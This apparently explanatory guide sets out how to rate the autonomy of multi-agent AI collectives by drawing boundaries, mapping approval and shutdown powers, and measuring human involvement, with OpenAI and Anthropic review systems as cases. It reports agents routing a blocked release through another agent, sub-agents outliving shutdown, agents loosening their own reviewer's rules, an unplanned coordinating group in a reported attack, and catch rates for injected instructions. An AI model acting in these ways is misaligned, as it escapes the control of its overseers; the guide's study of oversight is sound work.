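Auditors also have to decide how to treat a supplier's work. The US Department of Labor (2022) published a comparison of two kinds of audit. In the first, a SOC 2 examination of a service company's controls, management may choose an "inclusive" or a "carve-out" method for its suppliers. *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, explains that under the carve-out method the supplier's services are outside the examination's scope. In the second, a cybersecurity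 risk management examination, management has no such choice and is responsible for every control, including those a third party performs.

The stricter practice suits an autonomy rating. A rater may place a reviewer outside the boundary but should still describe that reviewer. If the membership tests conflict, it is best to publish one rating with the reviewer included and one without. The rater should also fix the boundary before counting any approvals, so that nobody can choose the boundary that gives the lowest level.

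### ALFUS and the parts a system needs

In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) count something as part of the system mainly if the work requires it. ALFUS is a US government framework for describing the autonomy of robots, and its account of an unmanned system starts with a robotic vehicle that has nobody aboard. The devices people use to control the vehicle, and any other supporting subsystems, belong to the system if the vehicle needs them to reach its goals. The whole still counts as an unmanned system even if the supporting subsystems have people in them and are physically larger than the robot or do more of the processing.

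The rule prevents a developer from leaving inconvenient parts out of the system being rated. If a drone can't find its target without a team of analysts, any description of what the drone can do must include the analysts' work. Including people this way does not automatically raise the rating, because ALFUS scores independence from humans separately.

ALFUS covers physical machines, but a rater could try its rule on the shop. The team can't release a change without the reviewer's approval, so the reviewer is necessary and belongs inside the boundary. The same argument puts the card network's inspector inside too, even if the inspector is a group of people at the network's headquarters. Under the outsider rule, the inspector's refusals would then no longer count. An adviser whose comments the coders may ignore would stay outside, because the team can manage without it. Any binding check would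 become internal because it was binding, so no collective could have strong external oversight.

Huang and colleagues require the extra subsystems to play a supporting role, but this requirement doesn't settle where to draw the boundary. One could argue that a reviewer with a veto does more than support, but a reviewer that catches a fault in the refund code is also helping the team reach its goal of working refunds.

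A more useful approach is to separate the need for a component's work from the need for its permission. The coders need only the inspector's permission, because they could still write and release software if the card network waived its inspections. The team needs the planner's work, because without the planner nobody would break the goals into tasks. ALFUS's rule is sound for components that do the work, but for components that only check it, it is better to consider who can replace or reconfigure them.

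### Agents that create agents

If the boundary is drawn as a list of five agents, the list is incomplete as soon as a coder starts a sixth. Arbel and colleagues cite the claim by Kimi K2.5's developer that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. They also imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or 18.

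A rater doesn't have to answer that question, because the source of the copies' authority matters more. A helper that acts on a member's authority is also a member. If a coder splits a job among 17 helpers and approves each piece, that adds 17 internal approvals, but the owner still makes two decisions a week.

The rating should note separately whether a collective can create agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts this power at the top of its own scale, where an agent at A0 may only observe, an agent at A3 may act alone within set limits, and an agent at A4 may also delegate limited authority to subordinates. The L1 to L5 scale doesn't cover this power, so one L4 collective may have a fixed number of agents while another can quickly add many more.

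Sub-agents can also keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent that started them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. They are still members, since nobody has withdrawn their authority. They are a serious defect in an L5 collective, because Feng and colleagues require an off switch that stops all activity. The remedies include shutdown signals that pass from each agent to the ones it started, time limits, and caps on how many sub-agents may run at once. A cap can be written into the boundary, for example "the five named agents and at most ten helpers".

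### Collectives inside collectives

Suppose a retailer places the shop team, a purchasing team and a customer-service team under one coordinating agent. The coordinator writes the Monday goals and settles the two weekly disputes, and the human owner keeps only an off switch. Under the outsider rule, the shop team alone is still L4, with the coordinator as its approver. The whole collective is L5, because the coordinator is inside its boundary.

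*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property *compositional* if a system has it whenever every agent in the system does. Close supervision is not compositional, because each of the warehouse's two purchasing agents is closely supervised but the pair is not.

Not every subgroup needs a rating. SEBoK's *System of Systems (SoS) (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, sets out two tests used by engineers who build large systems out of smaller ones. The components must be able to operate usefully if someone takes the larger system apart, and they must actually operate independently. Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* explains the second test as management by separate organisations under their own policies and rules. The shop team could run without the rest of the retailer, so it is worth rating separately,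 even though it shares an owner with the other teams. The two coders alone would have no planner and no way to release anything, so a customer would learn very little from a separate rating for them.

*Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) defines independent management more precisely: components are independent if they share no part of their missions, and only the parent system may assign a mission to a component. If the customer-service team began sending faults to the coders without going through the coordinator, the shop team would no longer be a separately managed unit. A rater should then consider drawing one boundary around both teams.

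### Agents from different organisations

The tests disagree most when several organisations' agents work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent acts for a different *principal*, meaning a person or organisation. Every agent is necessary to the task because it holds documents, passwords and instructions that the others can't see, but each serves its own principal's goals.

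For example, the shop's buying agent might negotiate a hosting contract with a supplier's selling agent while a manager at the supplier approves every discount. The manager works for the supplier and oversees its agent, while the shop's owner may have approved nothing. A single level for the pair would hide this, so each principal needs a separate rating with only its own agents inside the boundary. Before deciding whose approvals count for whom, a rater has to tie each AI action to a human principal, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification.

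The same problem can arise within one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, including a division or a team. It also warns that when a customer's AI agent deals with a company's service agent, the system grows to include an agent the company doesn't control. Including the customer's agent is right when looking for risks, because it can cause failures. But an autonomy rating should exclude it, because the company can neither configure it nor stop it.

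*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* uses a much wider boundary, adding agents until no message leaves the system. This is convenient for proofs because any group of agents can then be treated as one bigger agent. For a shop on the open web, this boundary would include the suppliers, the card network and every customer with an AI assistant. None of the agents the shop deals with could then oversee it from outside, so the outsider rule would give almost every system a high rating.

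### Membership that changes during a run

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the boundary as an open problem in testing, because agents and the links between them may change while a system is running. A rater can handle most changes by defining the boundary with a rule, such as "every agent that takes tasks from the planner and that the shop's owner can reconfigure". The rule still works if the planner replaces both coders midweek. The rater also doesn't have to decide whether an agent is still the same one after its model, instructions and memory have all changed, a puzzle that Arbel and colleagues compare to the Ship of Theseus.

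A rule can keep the boundary fixed while the amount of oversight changes. Huang and colleagues distinguish a *nominal* level, which describes a system in general, from an *instantaneous* level, which may vary during a mission, though they left the exact definitions open. If the shop's reviewer fails one night and the owner approves urgent changes by hand, the team is briefly under close human supervision, but its nominal level is still L4. If the design lets the planner switch to a less supervised arrangement, the rater should report that arrangement too, even if the planner rarely uses it.

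Agents can also form groups that nobody designed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to run separately coordinated as a group. Ratings of individual agents can't describe such a group, so a rater has to compare the planned boundary with records of which agents actually communicate, and redraw it if they differ.

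### When to rate again

Feng and colleagues propose that an agent's certified level should lapse when its technical specification or its environment changes, for instance when it gains a tool that can alter a database. Minor updates could go through a faster review. A collective needs further triggers, because its rating can change while every agent in it stays the same. A rater should repeat the work when:

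- a binding reviewer joins, leaves or comes under different control;
- a member gains the power to reconfigure its own reviewer;
- members gain the power to create agents, or the cap on helpers rises;
- the collective gets a new user or becomes part of a larger collective;
- records show regular contact with agents outside the boundary that the rater didn't know about.

Replacing a coder with an identical one doesn't require a new rating. Neither does adding a helper within the cap, although this may change the count of actions.

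A system can change without anyone editing it. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* singles out three events in a nested system, which occur when a component joins, leaves, or finds that it can't fulfil one of its missions. The last is easy to miss because the list of members can stay the same. For example, if a coder can't fix the refund fault and the planner sends the job to another company's agent, no member has joined or left, but part of the work now happens outside the boundary.

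## Map who can approve, correct or stop each decision

The shop's owner decides two of 200 releases a week, but that figure covers only releases. It doesn't show who can spend the shop's money, give a coder access to customer records or rewrite the reviewer's checklist. After setting the boundary, the rater should list the kinds of decision the collective makes and find out who controls each.

### The decisions and the questions to ask

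Eight kinds of decision cover most of what a collective does: setting goals, planning, acting, releasing work, spending, changing permissions, changing the reviewer's rules and shutting down. A rater can leave out any that don't arise and split any that are too broad, for example by separating small purchases from large ones. For each kind, the rater records:

- who proposes the decision;
- who reviews it;
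- whether the review is binding and comes before the effect;
- who can overrule the result;
- whether the decision reaches a human.

The table lists the answers to these questions for the shop team. To fill every row, we assume that the planner can rent test servers and that the reviewer's checklist is a file stored with the shop's code.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who reviews | Binding, and before the effect? | Who can overrule | Does it reach a human? |
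|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Owner | Nobody | No review | Nobody | Always |
| Planning | Planner | Nobody | No review | Owner, the next Monday | No |
| Acting (editing a test copy of the shop) | Coders | Nobody | No review | Reviewer, at release | No |
| Releasing a change | Coders | Reviewer | Yes | Owner, if the agents escalate | 2 in 200 |
| Spending on test servers | Planner | Owner, from the monthly bill | No | Owner | Only afterwards |
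| Changing permissions | Owner | Nobody | No review | Nobody | Always |
| Changing the reviewer's checklist | Coders | Reviewer | Yes | Owner, if the agents escalate | Only if the agents escalate |
| Shutting down | Owner | Nobody | No review | Nobody | Always |

To find out whether a review is binding, the rater looks at what happens after an objection. OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on every code change its engineers propose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46 percent. Engineers clearly find the comments useful, but the review is not binding because they are free to ignore it.

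The same AI code reviewer can be purely advisory at one company and have binding findings at another. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, explains that its code reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change on their own. An engineer can make them binding by setting the release system to block changes based on the number of serious findings. A rater therefore has to check the settings of each installation.

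A review can also come too late to prevent harm. The shop's owner can cancel the test servers after reading the bill, but that won't recover the money already spent. The team can reverse a bad release within minutes but may still not recover the refunds the shop wrongly paid in the meantime. Late reviews belong on the map because they limit further damage, but the rater should record them as corrections rather than approvals.

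One person may be able to overrule a reviewer's refusal, and another may be able to stop an action the reviewer approved. If the planner could release a change that the reviewer had refused, the review would bind the coders but would only be advice to the planner.

If the answer to the last question is yes, the rater should note which human the decision reaches, whether that person also proposed it, and what happens if they don't answer. Oversight is much weaker if the work continues after an hour without a reply than if it waits for one.

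### Control over the reviewer's rules

The checklist row is the weakest part of the shop's map, even though it has a binding review. A coder can propose deleting the item that requires tests for payment code, and the reviewer judges the proposal by the current checklist. If no item protects the checklist itself, the reviewer may well approve the deletion.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 weekly changes affect payments. The reviewer would then approve or refuse 2,080 payment changes a year under the weaker rule. The records would show a review for each one, and the human involvement rate would still be 1 percent. A mistaken approval lets through one bad change, while control over the rules affects every later approval. Approving the deletion of the only copy of the customer database could do more harm than a year with a lax checklist, but in most cases a rater learns more from finding out who can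 edit the checklist than from examining any one decision made under it.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that controls who must approve changes to code stored on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A policy file kept with the code can set, for each part of the code, how many people must approve a change and whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, may approve it. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn the tool on, but an owner of the organisation's Claude account can turn it off everywhere.

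The tool reads its policy from the main version, so a proposal to loosen the policy must be approved under the existing one. Once that proposal is accepted, later changes are subject to the looser policy. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) objects that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. An agent that can approve edits to those files can help change how the agents behave in all their later work.

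A rater can test for this by tracing control backwards from each reviewer. The rater finds out who can change the reviewer's instructions, its model and the list of actions that skip review, then who can change the rules for those people or agents, and so on. The trace should end at a human. In the shop, it runs from the reviewer to the checklist and back to the reviewer, so no human controls the rules unless the agents disagree.

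The owner could fix this by requiring their own approval for any edit to the checklist. That might add one human decision a month, which would barely change the human involvement rate. But it would give the owner control over the standard used in all 200 weekly reviews.

### Reading the map from code and settings

A rater can fill in much of the map without running the collective. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers read the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. The framework's settings include whether an agent waits for a person. The researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. The last column in the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

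| Attribute | What the researchers looked for in the code | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether agents can run any code or only chosen tools | 0.30 |
| Environment | Whether agents run inside a sealed container | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Whether there is a limit on rounds of interaction | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Whether agents always, sometimes or never ask for human input | 0.65 |
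| Observability | Whether the system keeps logs or shows users what it is doing | 0.47 |

The method works best where a setting has a few fixed values. AutoGen's setting for human input has three: an agent can ask after every step, ask only about when to end, or never ask. The researchers disagreed most about actions, because developers can add tools that don't appear in the framework's settings. They reached a consensus that seven of the ten applications were in the highest autonomy category for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consult the user.

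Even a clear setting can mislead a rater about whether human approval is binding if the rater doesn't check the other settings. An agent set to ask a person after every step will wait for an answer unless the developer has also set up an automatic reply, which may let it continue after a delay without a person's approval.

Collectives are also harder to rate because one agent may talk to the user while many others work without any human input. Cihon and colleagues describe two such applications, Dream Team for developing software and GraphRAG for answering questions from data. Each has one agent that requires a human and several that don't, yet the consensus scores put Dream Team in the highest autonomy category for human involvement and GraphRAG in the lowest. With a single score for the whole application, the rater has to favour either the agent that requires a human or the agents that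 don't, whereas the decision map can record both.

The five attributes also leave out how agents check one another. Cihon and colleagues reserve interactions between agents for future work, so a rater who wants to record internal oversight must separately find the code that sends a proposal to a reviewer and see what the program does if the reviewer refuses it.

Cihon and colleagues list four things that can't be found in the code: behaviour that emerges only in complex settings, adjustments to users' replies, dependence on outside services, and the effects of an agent's actions on its surroundings. Two incidents at Anthropic show how much these things can matter.

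The first involved an agent that investigates faults in live software. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, this agent could only write documents, post in company channels and read logs, so it could not release a fix itself. After a model upgrade, it used a company channel to ask another agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review stopped the request, as Anthropic had intended, but a map of only the first agent's own permissions would have missed this route to a release. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to account for its access to other agents.

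InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the second incident, one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A rater could have learned from the settings that a reviewer sends faulty work back, but not that the process might continue all night.

It is best to draw the map from the code first, which takes little effort and can be done safely before anyone switches the collective on, and then compare it with records of actual use. If the records contain an approval, a message or a release that the map doesn't allow for, the map is wrong. This check depends on good records. According to Clinton, Anthropic logs every automated approval, every use of a tool and every message between agents, but many operators will have less complete records.

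### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the user's computer. Inside it, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for most other things, such as contacting a website or editing files elsewhere. Until April 2026, users could either keep the default mode, in which a person approved each action that crossed the sandbox boundary, or choose full access mode, which had no boundary or approvals.

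In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a third mode, in which a second Codex agent makes these decisions instead of the user. They argue for keeping the roles separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle. The second agent only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

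A request goes through the following steps, which OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, sets out in detail:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox until it needs to do something outside it, and asks for approval.
2. The reviewing agent receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the results of earlier actions. It doesn't see the main agent's private reasoning.
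3. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the main agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user.
4. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the main agent's turn.

The review is binding and happens before the action takes effect. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry. It takes the user's wishes into account, but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

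| Decision | Who controls it | Does it reach a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting inside the sandbox | Main agent, without review | No |
| Crossing the sandbox boundary | Reviewing agent | Only if the main agent stops to ask |
| Operating an app on the user's computer | User, who approves the app | Yes |
| Exempting commands from review | User, by writing a rule | Yes, when the user writes the rule |
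| Changing the reviewer's policy | User or employer; the employer's version takes precedence | Yes, when someone edits the policy |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the mode with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The main agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where no review was needed. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for the user.

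The same 10,000 actions give a human involvement rate for each mode:

| Mode | Actions that reach a human | Human involvement rate | Actions another agent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 720 | 7.2% | 0 |
| Auto-review | 3 | 0.03% | 720 |
| Full access | 0 | 0% | 0 |

This assumes that Codex would attempt the same actions in every mode, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's settings. But the gap between the modes is too large for these caveats to matter much.

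A rater who published only the human involvement rate would give nearly the same figure to Auto-review, which has a binding reviewer, and full access, which has none. The two differ by three actions in 10,000, and at that rate most sessions of 1,000 actions would never stop for a person. Even among the 720 boundary-crossing actions, Auto-review's rate is only 0.4 percent. Yet under Auto-review a second agent examined all 720 and stopped seven that would have run under full access.

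The rate therefore needs an entry beside it for internal review, such as "a separate agent reviews 7.2 percent of actions before they run".

Manual approval is also weaker than its 7.2 percent figure suggests. Trębacz and colleagues report that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack the expertise or are tired of being asked. Frequent requests also lead them to grant full access.

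Other users write rules that exempt too much from review. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with "python", a programming language in which one can write almost any program. OpenAI warns that rules this broad can erase the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar mode that drops rules known to allow arbitrary code when the user switches it on. A rater should therefore read the exemptions along with the reviewer's policy. Codex also has a setting that stops it from asking for approval at all. When that setting is on, the reviewer has nothing to review, even if the user has selected Auto-review.

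Trębacz and colleagues tested whether the reviewer needlessly blocks actions by running it on real requests that users had approved. It approved 99.1 percent of them. Including actions that never needed review, 99.93 percent of all actions went ahead.

They measured the catch rate on artificial cases, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use:

| Test | Share the reviewer caught |
|---|---|
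| The agent oversteps its task, for example by sending out data or weakening security | 90.3% |
| Hidden instructions in outside text lead the agent to run hostile code, leak secrets or upload files | 99.3% |
| A difficult set of monitoring tests, in which refusing any one action in a run counts as a catch | 96.1% |

The second figure falls to 90.2 percent if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The first figure is harder to explain away because it means the reviewer missed about one overstepping action in ten.

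Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. Testers found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands. Auto-review also isn't designed to catch a model deliberately hiding its aims, partly because it never sees the 92.8 percent of actions that stay inside the sandbox.

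### Anthropic's review of its own code

Anthropic's process has more layers, and people still approve some of the changes. It has also changed quickly, so any map of it needs a date. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) described a team of agents that looked for bugs in nearly every proposed change at the company but did not approve any, because approval was "still a human call". By October, some changes to Claude Code needed no human approval. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) introduced tools for customers in which Claude can approve changes if the customer's policy allows it.

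The most detailed account concerns the team that develops Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90 percent of the code. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Claude tests each change and a second agent reads it before anyone formally proposes it. The change then goes through these layers:

| Layer | Who checks | Can it stop the change? | Does it need a person? |
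|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Ordinary software | Yes | No |
| Bug review | Claude agents, with other agents voting on each finding | Yes, until someone resolves the findings | No |
| Security review | A separate Claude review | Yes, until someone resolves the findings | No |
| Approval by risk | A classifier, then up to two people | Yes | Depends on the risk |
| After release | The author and on-call staff | No, but they can switch it off or reverse it | Yes |

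In the approval layer, a classifier (a program that sorts changes by risk) assigns each change zero, one or two human reviewers. This assignment needs its own row on the map, because a wrong "low risk" label removes the human without anyone approving or refusing anything. Mawer recommends letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. The Claude Code team is less strict, but limits the risk by requiring human review of changes to certain parts of the code, whatever the classifier's label.

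*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), which summarises the team's rules, lists those parts as billing, the updater that installs new versions on users' machines, and the files that control the automated tests. The test files are a good choice because anyone who can edit them can weaken a check that every later change has to pass. Elsewhere at Anthropic, according to Clinton, entire codebases require strict human approval. Where Claude does approve changes, people later inspect a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. They can then correct a change but not block it, because it is already in the code.

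Anthropic also controls changes to the reviewers. Clinton says that a new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where it can only post comments for a person to approve, until the security team trusts it. According to paddo, the Claude Code team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't improve the reviewer's score on a set of past incidents. After the night of fifty review rounds, the team also made the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change.

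Agents now make corrections too. On the Claude Code team, when a reviewer finds a problem, an agent often fixes it before the author gets back, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026). In the version Anthropic sells, the agent that makes these fixes is designed not to approve or merge changes, so it can't approve its own fixes. A map should list the power to correct separately from the power to approve, so that raters can check that no agent has both for the same piece of work.

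Even where the process requires a person, that person may not be independent. The Claude Code team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author. According to Anthropic's customer documentation, if a policy requires one person, the author can be that person and nobody else has to look; if it requires none, a change written by a program can go through without any person seeing it. The Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, but a customer's GitHub rule that requires one approval may accept Claude's. The rater has to check whether a required approval must come from a human, and whether it must come from someone other than the author.

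The layers may also be less independent than they look. paddo points out that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all share any blind spot the model has. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug. paddo acknowledges that the figures are rough, because a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 and some of the code changed between the two reviews. They are still a good reason to name each AI reviewer's model on the map.

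## Measure how much humans are involved

The decision map shows who can step in, but not how often anyone does. Suppose the shop team works around the clock, and the owner spends two hours a week on it and makes two decisions, both concerning the 40 changes that affect payments. Five ways of measuring the owner's involvement give quite different figures for that week.

| Measure | The shop's figure | What it leaves out |
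|---|---|---|
| Human approvals, changes and stops per action | 2 of 200 changes, or 1% | Whether those two mattered more than the other 198 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.012 | How much work the agents do in an hour |
| Time between interventions | 3.5 days on average | How many agents are working in the meantime, and whether anyone is watching |
| Human share of working time | 2 of 842 hours, or 0.24% | What the person has the power to do |
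| Share of consequential decisions that reach a human | 2 of 40 payment changes, or 5% | Everything the rater didn't class as consequential |

Some of these figures can change even when human control stays the same. If the owner switches to a model that works twice as fast, the team might submit 400 changes a week and escalate four. Interventions per hour would double, but the share of changes that reach the owner would stay at 1 percent. All five figures also count approvals that the owner gives without looking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the real autonomy level is then higher than the stated one.

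Lassiter and Bent list two formulas for "human intervention rate", one per task and one per step. Suppose each of the 200 changes takes 30 steps, for a total of 6,000 steps a week. The owner intervenes once on each of two changes in one week, and ten times on one troublesome change the next week.

| | Interventions per step | Share of changes with any intervention |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 of 6,000, or 0.03% | 2 of 200, or 1% |
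| Second week | 10 of 6,000, or 0.17% | 1 of 200, or 0.5% |

Human involvement rose between the two weeks on one measure and fell on the other. A developer who can choose the formula after seeing the data can report whichever trend looks better.

### ALFUS's human-independence axis

ALFUS, the US government framework for robots, doesn't rely on one measure. It scores a machine's independence from people on a separate axis, and Huang and colleagues propose several measures for it:

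- the share of mission time during which an operator interacts with the machine;
- the share of the plan that people made in advance;
- the level at which people give orders, from assigning a whole mission down to controlling individual motors;
- how well the machine knows whom to contact and what to tell them;
- the operator's workload.

They suggest bands for interaction time, based on the percentage of the mission during which the operator is busy. A machine that occupies its operator for 66 to 95 percent of the mission is near the bottom of the axis, just above remote control. The middle band is 36 to 65 percent, the next is 6 to 35 percent, and at the top the percentage approaches zero.

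ALFUS also has a midpoint of "about 50 % operator input", but this is part of its overall description of a mid-level system, which also covers the difficulty of the system's missions and surroundings. On the human-independence axis, the nearest equivalent is a level called "shared", at which person and machine contribute about equally. Huang and colleagues allow anything from 45 to 55 percent and note that this level needn't fall in the middle of the scale.

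Huang and colleagues keep the axes separate because a scale that counted only human interaction would rate a washing machine as highly autonomous, since it needs nobody during a wash cycle. ALFUS therefore also scores the complexity of the mission and of the environment. This is less of a break with the L1 to L5 scale than it seems, because they still use "autonomy level" for the human-independence axis alone and treat the other two as context. Under both approaches, a washing machine can run without people, but a reader also needs to know that it only washes clothes. Readers likewise need to know what a collective does, because a team of agents that sorts old photographs unattended may have the same human involvement rate as one that pays invoices unattended.

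Huang and colleagues considered averaging the three axes into one number but thought the result would probably be too simple to be useful. In their example, systems that score 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and human independence, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6, all average 5, even though the second does simple work almost alone and the third does hard work with more help. The same objection applies to a single "oversight score" that adds human approvals to agents' reviews, since extra agent reviews could offset lost human approvals in the score.

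### One person and 10,000 agents

An even split between person and machine doesn't mean much when the number of machines can grow a thousandfold, though it is easy to picture with one operator and one robot.

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The arithmetic is simple if we assume that all 10,000 agents ran throughout and one person watched throughout, though neither is likely to be exactly true, since OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. With *n* agents and one person working for the same time, the human share of working time is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

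| Agents | Agent-hours | Person-hours | Human share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 50% |
| 100 | 8,800 | 88 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 880,000 | 88 | 0.01% |

Under ALFUS's bands, the system's rating would rise from the middle of the human-independence axis to the top, but the person has the same powers in every row. They can read what the agents write, give new instructions and shut everything down.

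The share of working time is a fair measure of how thinly a person's attention is spread, because nobody can follow 10,000 agents as closely as one. Spread evenly, 88 hours comes to about 32 seconds per agent, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or more than eight a second. But the share is a poor measure of what that person controls.

OpenAI's researchers controlled a lot. They chose the problems and told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove that the equations always behave well. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others, including the group that found the answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved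 One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and under the mathematicians' direction, and both descriptions are fair.

Suppose the researchers gave ten such instructions. They would make up less than 0.001 percent of the messages, but that share can understate human involvement because a single instruction could redirect thousands of agents. The time between interventions would be about nine hours, whether there were ten agents or 10,000. This measure can overstate human involvement because it ignores how much work the agents do between interventions. In nine hours, 10,000 agents do as much work as one agent does in ten years.

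It is safer to publish the number of agents, the hours they ran and the hours people spent separately than to publish only a ratio. Readers can still calculate any ratio from these figures, and can see when a ratio fell only because agents were added.

### Few words, much control

Human involvement can also be measured as a share of text. The best-known figure of this kind comes from the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. A human researcher gives a question to an agent that acts as principal investigator. That agent recruits specialist agents, such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and they discuss the problem in meetings. Every project also has a critic agent that looks for faults in the others' work.

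The team designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins similar to antibodies, to attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Pak's laboratory tested them and found that two bound to the spike protein of recent variants. Human researchers wrote about 1 percent of the words in the agents' conversations, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*.

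People have used the 1 percent figure to mean different things. In Stanford University's *Researchers create 'virtual scientists' to solve complex biological problems* (2025), Zou estimates that people intervene about 1 percent of the time. A later commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, counts oversight and laboratory experiments together as about 1 percent of the content. These numbers could easily differ, because a scientist who wrote "yes, go on" in every meeting would intervene in all of them while contributing very few words.

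People can exert a lot of control over a project with few words. The researchers chose the question, and their budget limit ruled out ideas the laboratory couldn't afford to test. When the agents asked for more software, people decided whether to provide it. They could read every transcript and redirect the project. They also did all the physical experiments, which a count of words in meetings would leave out.

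But the agents also made some large decisions. They decided who should be on the team and chose nanobodies over ordinary antibodies, which shaped the rest of the project. A rater who looked only at the 1 percent might call the Virtual Lab L5, but the guidance researchers gave at key moments sounds more like the consultant's role at L3.

Internal oversight also lowers the human share of the text, because the critic's comments count toward the total. Suppose a scientist writes 1,000 words of a 100,000-word project, then adds a second critic that writes another 25,000. The human share falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, so the scientist looks less involved despite having written the same words.

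It helps to record what each human contribution does. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for teams of people and agents, divides human involvement into clarification, feedback and control. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback corrects a draft or a plan, and control means approving, refusing or taking over an action. The scientist's choice of question doesn't fit any of these neatly, so a rater should list goals separately. The categories are still useful because they let a rater count a veto differently from an answer about which airport a traveller prefers.

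More involvement isn't always better, either, so a high human involvement figure is not evidence of good oversight. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent has to move a passenger to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it keeps the original business-class cabin and changes the booking without permission. It gets the booking right when it works with a person as an equal partner. It also gets it right when the person leads, but takes 50 percent more turns. Across the tests, equal partnership led to success on up to 65.4 percent of the tasks that failed without a human, while giving people still more authority sometimes made results worse.

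### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of these measures. It covers millions of interactions from the coding agent Claude Code and from businesses that build products on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and measure each *turn*, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

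| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | No change |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | More autonomy |
| Human interventions per session, among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | More autonomy |
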